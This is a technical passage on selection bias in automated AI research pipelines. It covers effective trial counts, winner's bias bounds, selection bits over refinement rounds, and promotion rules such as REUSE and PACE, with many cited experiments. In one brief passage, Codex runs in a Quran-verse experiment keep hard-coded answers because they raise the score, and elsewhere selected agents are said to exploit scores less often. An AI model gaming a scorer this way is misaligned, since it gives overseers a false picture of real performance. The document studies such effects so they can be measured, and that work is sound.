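The last row is the "lottery" that some of Anthropic's agents played by rerunning one model. A hundred reruns of a single method still give a hundred chances to get lucky. Only similarity between the candidates' errors reduces the chance of a lucky result, so lowering the trial count because the proposals read alike may be a correction in the wrong direction.

### Two or sixteen

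Suppose 100 candidates are equally good and each pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*. With a standard deviation of 1, each error can be written as a common part plus a part of its own:

error of candidate *i* = √*ρ* · *C* + √(1 − *ρ*) · *Eᵢ*

where *C* and all the *Eᵢ* are independent standard normal variables. Averaging the *N* errors leaves the common part as it is and shrinks the rest, so the average has variance *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*. An average of *n* independent errors has variance 1/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the Kish formula:

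*n* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

For 100 candidates and a correlation of 0.5, *n* is 1.98.

Best-of-*N* works differently. The common part adds the same amount to every score and averages zero over many searches, so the winner's expected luck comes entirely from the candidates' own parts:

expected maximum = √(1 − *ρ*) · *m*

This is 0.71 × 2.51 = 1.77, which matches the best of about 16 independent draws.

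So the same hundred candidates count as 2 independent draws for an average and 16 for a maximum. The gap widens in larger pools, because the Kish count can never exceed 1/*ρ*, while the maximum keeps growing. With 1,000 candidates the Kish count is still 2, but the winner's luck is 2.29, the same as from about 56 independent draws.

The Kish count is the right one when agreement among candidates is used as evidence. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) describes sixteen agents, all running the same model, that repeatedly arrived at the same set of leading materials. The paper treats this as evidence that the result is stable across repeated attempts by the same model, not as independent confirmation. If the agents' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the sixteen agents would count as fewer than two independent ones.

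The √(1 − *ρ*) rule describes the average over many searches. With an error of 2.5 points per score, the winning score among the 100 candidates overstates that candidate's quality by 4.4 points on average, compared with 6.3 if the errors were independent. In any single search, though, the shared part of the error also moves all the scores up or down together, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

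Hu and Tang found that the rewrites they compared shared 40% to 56% of the error variance in their measured gains. Most of this overlap comes from the comparison itself. Each gain is a rewrite's score minus the score of the same current instruction, so any luck in the current instruction's score affects every gain. If the rewrites are no more like one another than like the current instruction, the correlation between the errors in their gains is exactly 0.5.

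### Eigenvalue counts and exact copies

In a real pool, some pairs of candidates are more alike than others. Eigenvalue counts account for this by using the whole table of correlations. Each of the table's *N* eigenvalues measures how much of the total variation lies in one of *N* separate directions, and together they sum to *N*. A common count divides the square of their sum by the sum of their squares. *Flow-Support-Weighted Proposals for Test-Time Verified VLA Policies* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a count of this form to measure how many directions a robot's proposed movements vary in.

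When every pair has the same correlation *ρ*, one eigenvalue is 1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ* and the others are all 1 − *ρ*, so this count simplifies to *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*²). Another version takes the exponential of the entropy of each eigenvalue's share of the total, which gives more weight to directions with small eigenvalues.

| Correlation, for 100 candidates | Kish | Squared eigenvalues | Entropy of eigenvalues | Independent draws with the same expected maximum |
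|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 50 | 85 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 19 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | just under 3 |

The entropy version comes closest to the right count for a maximum, but exact copies show that it is unreliable. Suppose the 100 candidates are really ten ideas, and copies of an idea share one stored score. The winner is then the best of ten scores, however the copies are distributed. If each idea appears ten times, all three formulas correctly give 10. If one idea appears 91 times and the other nine appear once each, the correct count is still 10, but the Kish and squared-eigenvalue counts fall to 1.2 and the entropy count to 1.6.

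Like many others, Zhao and colleagues put the similarity between candidates into the Kish formula, but they warn that the result measures redundancy, not the number of independent draws. Repeated samples from one generator can be statistically independent and still almost identical when the generator does nearly the same thing every time. They add in an appendix that neither the redundancy measure nor the number of independent draws determines how well best-of-*N* will do.

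### Bounds that do not assume normal errors

The √(1 − *ρ*) rule relies on normal errors. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, proved limits for errors of any shape. For *M* candidates with unbiased scores and a total error variance of *V*, the expected largest error is at most:

- √((*M* − 1)/2*M*) · √*V* if the errors are independent
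- ((*M* − 1)/*M*) · √*V* if no two errors are negatively correlated
- √((*M* − 1)/*M*) · √*V* with no restriction on how the errors depend on each other

The limit is higher for correlated errors than for independent ones because the second class includes errors that are uncorrelated but still linked, such as when one randomly chosen candidate always gets a large bonus. The limits are also loose. For the eight finalists of the invented pipeline, with an error of 2.5 points each, the first two are 4.7 and 6.2 points, compared with 3.6 for independent normal errors. For the 128 ranked candidates, they are 20 and 28 points, compared with 6.5.

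A more general inequality in the same paper is more useful here, because it subtracts the variance of the average error:

expected largest error ≤ √((*M* − 1)/*M*) · √(*V* − *M* · Var(average error))

If all errors have standard deviation *σ* and every pair has correlation *ρ*, the right-hand side becomes *σ*(*M* − 1)√((1 − *ρ*)/*M*). The factor √(1 − *ρ*) therefore appears in the limit even when the errors are not normally distributed.

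Viakhirev and colleagues also measured how much selection inflates the winning score in practice. They scored eight configurations of one 7-billion-parameter language model on MMLU-Pro, with a budget of 64 questions. The winning score exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by an average of 3.09 points when all eight answered the same 64 questions, and by 18.87 points when each answered eight questions of its own.

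Much of that difference comes from the shorter tests. The largest of the eight errors averaged 5.15 points with shared questions and 24.07 with separate ones, 4.7 times as much. Having an eighth as many questions accounts for a factor of 2.8. If the errors were normal, a correlation of about 0.6 between configurations would account for the rest. Whatever the cause, a pipeline should score all its candidates on the same items.

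### Similar models and worn-out tests

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that similarity between models is one reason image benchmarks survived years of reuse. They compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs and counted an image as an agreement if both models got it right or both got it wrong. The average agreement was 85%, compared with the 62% expected if the models' mistakes were independent.

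The agreement rate between two models can be converted into a correlation between their errors. If each model passes a share *p* of the items and the correlation is *ρ*, they disagree on a share 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *ρ*). At the classifiers' average accuracy of 75.6%, agreement of 85% means a correlation of about 0.6. Mania and colleagues also examined models from an automated architecture search on CIFAR-10, which agreed on 97.5% of images. The correlation is again about 0.6 despite the higher agreement, because the models were 96.8% accurate and would have agreed on most images anyway.

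Their bound mostly replaces the number of models with the size of a "similarity cover", a set of reference models chosen so that every candidate closely agrees with one that is at least as accurate and one that is no more accurate. The ordinary bound allows 257,397 models on 50,000 test images before the chance that any score is off by more than one percentage point exceeds 5%. Accounting for similarity allows about four times as many, or 10 to 12 times as many in the architecture search, a gain of 2 to 3.6 bits. The multiple for the architecture search rises to more than 10,000 under the stronger assumption that each image is either easy for every model or one on which the models err independently. Pairwise agreement alone therefore leaves the size of the reduction largely undetermined.

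Mania and colleagues asked whether the resemblance was limited to image classification. It apparently isn't, since every pair of configurations was positively correlated in all four of Viakhirev and colleagues' language-model tests. However, those configurations were settings of a single model, and one of the study's five pools of small classifiers contained a negatively correlated pair.

If a correlation of 0.6 also holds for the invented pipeline's test items, and luck in training is independent, the effective error falls from 2.5 to 2.0 points and the luck ceiling for 768 runs from 7.9 to 6.2. That is equivalent to about 100 independent runs. The Kish formula would give fewer than three runs and a ceiling of about 2 points, which is far too low. (Both figures ignore the fact that refined variants descend from earlier winners.)

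### How alike are machine-generated ideas?

Chen and colleagues classified the methods that Anthropic's agents proposed and found that agents working on the same failure mostly chose the same kind of training. For sycophancy, 98% of methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following one well-known paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

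Starting from different ideas made the agents' proposals more varied only at first. In one experiment on jailbreaks, some teams of five agents received five different human ideas and others received a single idea. The researchers sorted the proposals into eight families and measured their variety by entropy, which would be 3 bits if the agents used all eight equally. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits and those with one at 1.5. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs all teams were near 0.4 bits, equivalent to about 1.3 equally used families.

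These labels are too coarse for counting trials. Two methods in the same family can differ in their data, settings and added techniques, and scores kept rising while the families stayed the same. The 98% also describes what kinds of methods were used and doesn't measure whether their errors on the benchmark are correlated.

Counting duplicates measures this more directly. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si and colleagues had a language model write 4,000 short ideas on each topic and found only 200 that were not duplicates. New batches increasingly repeated old ones. If duplicates always received the same score, the trial count would fall by 95%, but the expected maximum would fall by only 24%, from 3.62 to 2.75 standard deviations. *Nova* (2024) showed that the duplicate rate also depends on the system around the model. Planning new literature searches between rounds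 produced 3.4 times as many unique novel ideas.

Small samples can hide duplication among candidates. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) reports that 24 research directions, which Claude Haiku wrote for different researchers, formed 22 distinct groups. A stock of only 200 equally likely ideas would give a similar result, since 24 random draws from it would contain about 22.7 distinct ideas on average. Scoring ideas one at a time also hides duplication. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a thousand ideas can each count as novel compared with the literature and still follow a handful of templates.

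Mixing models seems to help only a little. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) examined 219,655 ideas generated with five language models and five agent systems, measuring breadth as the average distance between text embeddings. Within a research area, this distance was 0.554 for AI ideas and 0.599 for human papers. It rose only to 0.570 between ideas from different language models. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 leading models from four providers proposed similar hypotheses in two areas of natural science, even when the task was open-ended.

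Candidates from separate runs may add more to the count than extra candidates from the same run. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) followed eight runs of a research agent that began from the same state with the same model. The runs levelled off at very different scores, and each run's submissions mostly stayed in one region, which the paper calls an "idea basin". Candidates from one run are therefore likely to be more alike than candidates from different runs, and a single correlation for the whole pool would miss this difference.

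### Should a pipeline report the lower number?

The case for a lower count is accuracy. Treating correlated errors as independent overstates luck, so a pipeline will reject some real improvements.

Developers, or the agents themselves, can manipulate the Kish count. If they start with 100 independent candidates and add 900 copies of a mediocre one, the count drops from 100 to 1.2, although the original candidates have as many chances to get lucky as before. Among equally good candidates, adding more can never reduce the expected largest error, so a count that falls when candidates are added can't be right for best-of-*N*. This problem is separate from Gençay's variance dilution and is another reason to keep the full count while a search is running and correct it only in the final report.

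A lower count also means that the pipeline searched less. If 4,000 correlated ideas are equivalent to 200 independent ones, the true quality of the best idea is only what 200 independent draws would give. Developers who cite 4,000 as evidence of a thorough search but 200 as the number of trials are choosing whichever figure makes their result look better.

The evidence is less clear on whether narrow searches give worse results. *FML-bench* (2025), a test of research agents on machine learning problems, found that more varied exploration was associated with better results on five tasks. A later version, *FML-bench* (2026), compared six agents on 18 tasks and found no significant association between the variety of solutions and final performance. Chen and colleagues also found no association. When they accepted only ideas that a judge model rated as surprising, benchmark scores matched or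 beat those from ordinary runs. In the Petri audits, the resulting method was much safer on power seeking but less safe on sycophancy.

Zhao and colleagues' robot experiments may explain why the evidence is mixed. Adding random noise to the proposed movements increased their spread about fifteenfold and cut the success rate on one set of tasks from 54.9% to 39.8%. Training the model to keep several workable movements available increased the spread sevenfold and raised the success rate slightly, to 56.4%. With eight attempts, the chance that at least one would succeed rose from 57.6% to 63.0%. Variety helps a search when it includes better candidates, but the distance between two texts or movements does not measure whether it does.

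### Measuring the luck directly

A pipeline can account for luck in the choice of test items without estimating an effective number of candidates. If equally good methods typically disagree on a share *d* of *n* items, the part of a score's error that can affect which method wins has a standard deviation of √(*d*/2*n*). For example, disagreement on 51 of 400 items gives a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Multiplying the standard deviation by the expected maximum for the full number of candidates gives the winner's luck. The calculation needs only a record of which items each method passed.

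A larger experiment could show which count best predicts the luck in a winner's score. Developers would run all 128 trained methods from the ranking stage on a bank of 10,000 items, then draw thousands of 400-item tests from the bank. For each test, they would compare the winner's score with its score on the whole bank. The average difference is the luck that selection produces, which they could compare with the prediction from each count. This would take about four times as many answers as the pipeline's 768 benchmark runs, but no new training. Retraining some methods with new seeds would let developers include luck from training as well.

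The same bank would show how widely the methods differ in true quality, and therefore how much real search took place. It would not reveal a benchmark fault that inflates all the scores. If 98% of the methods use one kind of training and the benchmark overrates that kind, their scores are all too high by a similar amount, and comparing them with one another can't detect the error.

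## How should rounds of refinement be charged?

An effective number of trials describes a pool of finished candidates, but refinement has no fixed pool because each round's variants descend from the previous round's winner. In the invented pipeline, the winning line's ten rounds of best-of-8 account for 30 of the 40 bits of selection. Yet the pipeline made only 768 benchmark runs, and choosing one candidate from 768 takes log2 768, or about 9.6 bits.

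### Why 40 bits and 9.6 bits can both be right

The 9.6 bits measure how many scored candidates the pipeline chose from. That would be a fair total for the benchmark stages if one unchanging generator had written all 768 candidates. In refinement, the generator changes every round because the model modifies the last winner instead of starting over. After a few rounds, an ordinary variant may be a method that the model would almost never have written at the start.

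The 30 bits are measured relative to a line that keeps a random variant in each round. Such a line has a one-in-eight chance of picking the top scorer in any round, and about a one-in-a-billion chance (1 in 8¹⁰) of picking it in all ten. The pipeline got this result by writing 80 variants per line rather than a billion, because it never developed the ones it discarded.

In a simple model, each variant's score is its parent's score plus a random step from a standard normal distribution. If 80 runs are divided into ten rounds of eight variants, and the best variant in each round becomes the next parent, the score rises by an average of 1.42 per round, or about 14.2 in total. A line that kept a random variant each round would gain that much about once in 300,000 attempts. Choosing the best of 80 variants of the original method gains only 2.4 on average. Even choosing the best of 80 lines that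 have each taken ten random steps gains only 7.7, because without selection in every round, lines build on bad steps.

### When luck builds up

The steps in this model could be true quality or scorer error. If they are all error and every variant inherits its parent's error in full, the reported score after ten rounds is too high by 14.2 steps, compared with 2.4 for one choice among 80. If every run draws a new error, the errors don't accumulate, and the winner's score is too high by 1.42 standard deviations in the tenth round, just as in the first.

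Benchmark scores are somewhere in between. Retraining gives a variant new luck in training, but a variant that changes one setting will mostly pass the same test items as its parent. Suppose all methods have a true pass rate of 80%. A variant keeps its parent's result on a share *φ* of the 400 items, and on each of the others it has a fresh 80% chance of passing. Luck with the items has a standard deviation of 2 points, so the new part of it in each variant has variance *s*² = 4(1 − *φ*²). Luck in training adds a variance of 1.5², or 2.25. Choosing the best of eight on the total then raises the luck with items by

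*g* = 1.42 · *s*² / √(*s*² + 2.25)

in each round. The next variant keeps a share *φ* of whatever has built up, so after *T* rounds the inherited luck is

*g*(1 + *φ* + *φ*² + … + *φ*^(*T*−1)) = *g*(1 − *φ*^*T*) / (1 − *φ*)

| Item results a variant keeps | Luck with items after ten rounds | Luck in the last training run | Total overstatement, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.3 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
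| 50% | 3.7 | 1.4 | 5.1 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 1.7 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 4.1 | 1.8 | 5.9 |
| 99% | 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

Inheritance preserves luck from earlier rounds, but it also makes variants so alike that there is little new luck to select. The total therefore never reaches 14 full-sized steps. Its maximum is close to the 6.1 points that one choice among 80 unrelated, equally good methods would produce.

Luck also gets harder to keep as it grows. When a method passes 86% of the items but truly deserves 80%, any item that gets a fresh result is more likely to turn a pass into a fail than the reverse. If variants keep 90% of the results, the overstatement levels off at about 8 points however long the line runs. It could never exceed 20 points in this example, because the score can't exceed 100%. (The description-length bound for the 37 bits behind the winner allows nearly as much, 19 points.)

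In the whole pipeline, the lines also start with some luck from the ranking stage, and the final choice favours the luckiest line. With 90% of results kept, these two effects bring the overstatement to between 9 and 10 points, somewhat above the luck ceiling of 7.9 for 768 independent runs. If every run had completely new errors, the reported score would be the best of the last 64 and about 5.9 points too high. Real differences in quality would lower both overstatements.

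A test with 16 times as many items should reduce the effect of luck to about a quarter, which roughly matches the drop Hu and Tang measured when they went from 16 items to 256.

Score gains from faults in the scorer can build up much further than gains from luck, because a variant doesn't lose them by chance. In the Quran-verse experiment by Askarbekuly and colleagues, the three Codex runs tried 68 changes and kept 59. Once a hard-coded answer entered the program, it stayed because removing it would have worsened the score, and later changes could add more, limited only by the number of test rows.

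### Adding up selection over generations

Biologists had the same counting problem when they asked how much information natural selection has put into genomes. *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (Kimura, 1961) defines genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that a genome would arise by chance, a definition much like Yudkowsky's measure of optimization. Kimura estimated that evolution had accumulated on the order of 10⁸ bits since the Cambrian period began 500 million years ago.

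*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) quotes the physicist David MacKay, who summarised Kimura's limit as one bit per generation if a population can double in that time. When such a population stays the same size, half the offspring leave no descendants, so the limit matches the survival fraction from view one. Worden had reached a similar limit himself, but he agrees with MacKay that both results depend on the chosen model.

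*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) objects that Kimura's count has no upper limit, because the rarer a gene variant is before it spreads through a whole population, the larger the count. The same is true of a rare idea in a research pipeline. This is a good reason not to treat the bits as information stored in the final method, though they can still measure how improbable the result was.

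Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, worked out what a sum over generations does measure. They compared evolution under selection with evolution without it, using KL divergence. If both start from the same population, then

sum of the KL added in each generation = KL of the final population + KL of the routes that led to it

The last term is never negative, so the sum is an upper limit on how far selection has changed the outcome. For one line of the invented pipeline, each best-of-8 round adds 1.74 bits by the formula in view one. Ten rounds add 17.4 bits, so the final method's distribution is at most that far from the distribution under unselected refinement. In the simple model with normally distributed steps, the distance is about 15 bits, and the rest of the sum comes from differences in the route taken to reach the final method.

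In view one, by contrast, adding KL divergences gave too low a total for a tournament. The sum included only one of the 32 groups, although selection occurred in all of them. Counting every group gives 119 bits, a valid upper limit but far above the true total of 8.56. Biologists multiply by the population size for the same reason. If the pipeline's eight lines could borrow from one another, each round would add 8 × 1.74, or about 14 bits.

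The sum can be a very loose limit on the change in the final outcome. Hledík and colleagues describe selection so strong that only carriers of one gene variant reproduce, which makes the variant universal in one generation. If one individual in 100 carries the variant at the start, the sum is 664 bits, but the final outcome changes by only 6.6 bits.

Mutation makes the limit looser still. In one of their simulations, with 40 individuals and 1,000 gene positions, selection maintained about 88 bits of information for 200,000 generations. At the average cost they report, the sum would have grown by nearly 20,000 bits, because selection kept repairing the damage from mutation. Late rounds of refinement may be similar, since most changes to a good method probably make it worse.

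### Counting every possible history

A total that is too high can still support a guarantee. Sun and colleagues use one in REUSE, a rule for deciding when a search may replace its current system. They call a replacement that brings no real improvement a false promotion, and they identify three causes:

- Within-round selection: the best of several candidates in a round is likely to be a lucky one.
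- Repeated testing: more rounds give more chances of a mistake.
- Adaptive dependence: the search writes later candidates in response to earlier results on the same test items.

Ordinary corrections handle the first two causes by counting tests. To handle adaptive dependence, REUSE tells the search only which candidate it promoted, if any, and then counts the possible histories of these decisions. Suppose each round has *K* candidates and there have been *p* promotions before round *t*. The promotions could have fallen in any *p* of the *t* − 1 earlier rounds, and each could have gone to any of *K* candidates, so there are

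C(*t* − 1, *p*) · *K*ᵖ

possible histories, where C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose *p* rounds from *t* − 1. As with the transcripts in view two, each history leads to one particular current system and one set of *K* candidates, so every comparison that could arise is an ordinary statistical test. REUSE divides a total error budget *α* among all of them, giving each comparison

*δ* = *α* · *w*ₜ · *v*ₚ / (C(*t* − 1, *p*) · *K*^(*p*+1))

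where *w*ₜ = 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)) and *v*ₚ = 1/((*p* + 1)(*p* + 2)). Each set of weights adds up to 1, so the whole budget adds up to at most *α*. With *α* = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that every promotion in the entire run is a real improvement.

The invented pipeline promotes one of eight variants in every round, so there are 8¹⁰ possible histories after ten rounds. This is 30 bits, the same as adding 3 bits for each round. Most searches promote variants less often and use fewer bits per round. Two hundred rounds with three promotions use about 29 bits, of which 20 identify the rounds that had a promotion and 9 identify the variants promoted.

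REUSE tests a candidate on the items where the candidate and the current system differ. It calculates how often fair coin flips would favour the candidate as strongly. Half of *δ* goes to this test and half to estimating the size of the improvement. In the first round of the invented pipeline, a candidate that lost no items could pass by winning 11. In the tenth round, after nine promotions, it would have to win 49, a lead of 12 points on a 400-item benchmark.

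Sun and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of rules, a charge of roughly this size is unavoidable in long runs. They construct a search that attaches a useless feature to each small real improvement. A promotion shows that the test items happen to favour that feature. After enough promotions, the search combines the favoured features into a candidate that scores well but is no better than its parent. This resembles the majority-vote attack on Kaggle but needs only promotion decisions. The proof uses scores on a continuous scale, so it doesn't show that every rule for pass-or-fail tests must charge as much.

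### Testing one decision at a time

A less demanding approach controls the error of each decision and ignores earlier ones. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) treats each test as a series of bets. The test starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 whenever the candidate passes an item that the current system fails, or by 0.5 when the reverse happens. If the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins, the candidate replaces the current system. A candidate that is no better has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, no matter when the test stops. However, a run that tests 200 useless candidates could still accept ten of them on average.

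ZayxShawn tried the rule on language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters that were revising their own prompts, using 40 mathematics problems to compare versions. When no real improvement was available, keeping whichever version scored better led to 13 to 21 changes per run. An audit on 120 other problems found that 72% to 100% of these changes brought no gain, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted almost no changes. In another experiment, where a real improvement of about 18 points was available, the simpler rule gained all 18, while PACE gained only 14 because it was more cautious.

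### REUSE in a live search

Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with seven other rules on one task, predicting the type of forest cover from map data. In each of 200 rounds, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct proposed up to eight changes to the prediction program. Each rule ran 30 times with 2,000 evaluation items and 30 times with 10,000. They measured the real improvement on another 50,000 items that no rule could access. The optimism gap is the final improvement on the evaluation items minus the real improvement.

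| Rule, with 2,000 evaluation items | Real improvement, in points | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Optimism gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain best-of-*K* | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 0.43 |
| Elite (inspired by Google's AlphaEvolve) | 6.72 | 14.3 | 89 | 0.47 |
| PACE-style | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 0.31 |
| Bonferroni-style (*α* split over 1,600 tests) | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.05 |

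With 10,000 items, plain best-of-*K* still made 71 false promotions, but its optimism gap fell to 0.15 points. REUSE again made no false promotions, and its gap was 0.06 points. Both rules improved the program by 7.19 points.

The gaps are surprisingly small after so much selection. Across runs of plain best-of-*K* with 2,000 items, the gap averaged 0.43 points, or about 0.7 standard deviations (one standard deviation was about 0.6 points). The best of 1,600 independent, equally good candidates would score 3.4 standard deviations too high. The actual candidates differed in quality and were all settings of the same few standard programs, which reduced the effect of luck. Nearly a fifth of the promotions were false, but the worst of them lost only 0.89 points, and real improvements outweighed the losses.

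REUSE therefore made the record of promotions more trustworthy without making the final program better. It also produces a guaranteed minimum for the total improvement, but that minimum was far too low. In ten further runs, it averaged 0.74 points, while the measured improvement averaged 6.38.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the charge for histories than the table suggests. REUSE first screened candidates on 20,000 development examples and tested only the promising ones on the evaluation items. In the ten further runs, it averaged 4.3 tests over 200 rounds. Four yes-or-no decisions have only 16 possible histories, or 4 bits. REUSE's first test could also be about 200 times as lenient as a Bonferroni-style test, which probably explains much of its advantage over that rule. The Bonferroni-style rule made no false promotions either, although it ignores adaptive dependence.

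Another version of REUSE tested a candidate on the evaluation items in every round. It also made no false promotions, but with 2,000 items it promoted only one change per run on average. This result is a better measure of how much the full charge reduces promotions.

Lonkar proposes testing every candidate on fresh items, which would remove the need to count histories. In the invented pipeline, 400 new items for each of the ten rounds would come to 4,000. He also proposes a safeguard against small losses that add up. If each update may be 1 point worse than the last version on some ability, ten updates could lose 10 points, so his method compares each update with a fixed earlier version on these abilities. Lonkar tested his proposal only in a simulation, not on a real agent.

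### Evidence from coding and research agents

The forest-cover task gave a small model a short list of settings to change. Coding agents can write almost anything, and some have produced much larger gaps.

The clearest case is an experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of how fast AI agents operate computers. A coding agent tried to estimate a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. It developed 34 methods using results from six models, and the only feedback it received was the prediction error on those six. That error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model went from 3.90 to 4.00. Choosing one of 34 methods is only about 5 bits of selection, and a method can easily fit the peculiarities of just six models.

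*AppSci-Bench* (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 build AI systems and improve them against benchmarks the agents wrote themselves. These benchmarks had a median of 7.5 test cases. The average gain was 16.9 points on the agents' own benchmarks and 3.2 on the study's held-out one. In 6 of 24 steps, the score on the agent's own benchmark rose while the held-out score stayed the same. Some of the gap may be due to the two benchmarks measuring different things rather than to luck.

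The results of *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) are similarly ambiguous. It tested models on improving the software around an AI agent. In 115 of 162 runs, the final version's test score was lower than the best validation score seen during the search. The paper notes that this could be due to overfitting or a mismatch between the validation and test tasks.

The gains from other searches held up better. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) selected rewritten agents by a numerical grade and found no sign that the gains were specific to that grade. The selected agents also exploited their scores less often on a separate set of programming tasks. For work closer to model training, the best evidence is from Bertran and colleagues, whose tasks included language modelling and reward models. Their bound on the error rises with the number of improvements, as in REUSE. With 5,000 validation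 examples, it is 2.4 points at the first new record and 4.7 at the seventh.

Some rounds change nothing and shouldn't be charged. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) gave a coding agent four rounds to fix each of 55 software faults. Of the rounds in which the agent ran, 13% to 21% left the score unchanged with Claude Sonnet, and 52% to 59% did with the smaller Claude Haiku. A fixed charge of 3 bits a round would overstate the selection in a search like this.

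### What would settle the charge

A direct test would keep the number of benchmark runs fixed and change only how the rounds divide them. Three arrangements could each use 80 runs, starting from the same method. If variants keep 90% of their parent's item results, the model of inherited luck makes these predictions:

| Arrangement | Benchmark runs | Bits along the winner's path | Predicted overstatement, in points |
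|---|---|---|---|
| One round of best-of-80 | 80 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| Ten rounds of best-of-8 | 80 | 30 | 5.9 |
| Forty rounds of best-of-2 | 80 | 40 | 3.2 |

If the number of runs determines the overstatement, it should be the same for all three. If the bits along the path determine it, it should be largest for forty rounds of best-of-2. If inherited luck determines it, it should be smallest for those forty rounds.

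Developers should also repeat the ten-round search with fresh items in every round to measure how much of the overstatement comes from reusing the test. The model predicts that this would reduce the overstatement from 5.9 points to 2.5. Developers can check the 90% figure beforehand by comparing parents and variants item by item in the logs of earlier searches.

Each final method would need a score on a large unused test. About 100 lines per arrangement would measure the average overstatement to within roughly 0.2 points, which would take about 4,000 GPU hours per arrangement with the half-hour training runs of Anthropic's study. Starting with prompt revision would take much less compute, but only the version with model training would include luck in training.
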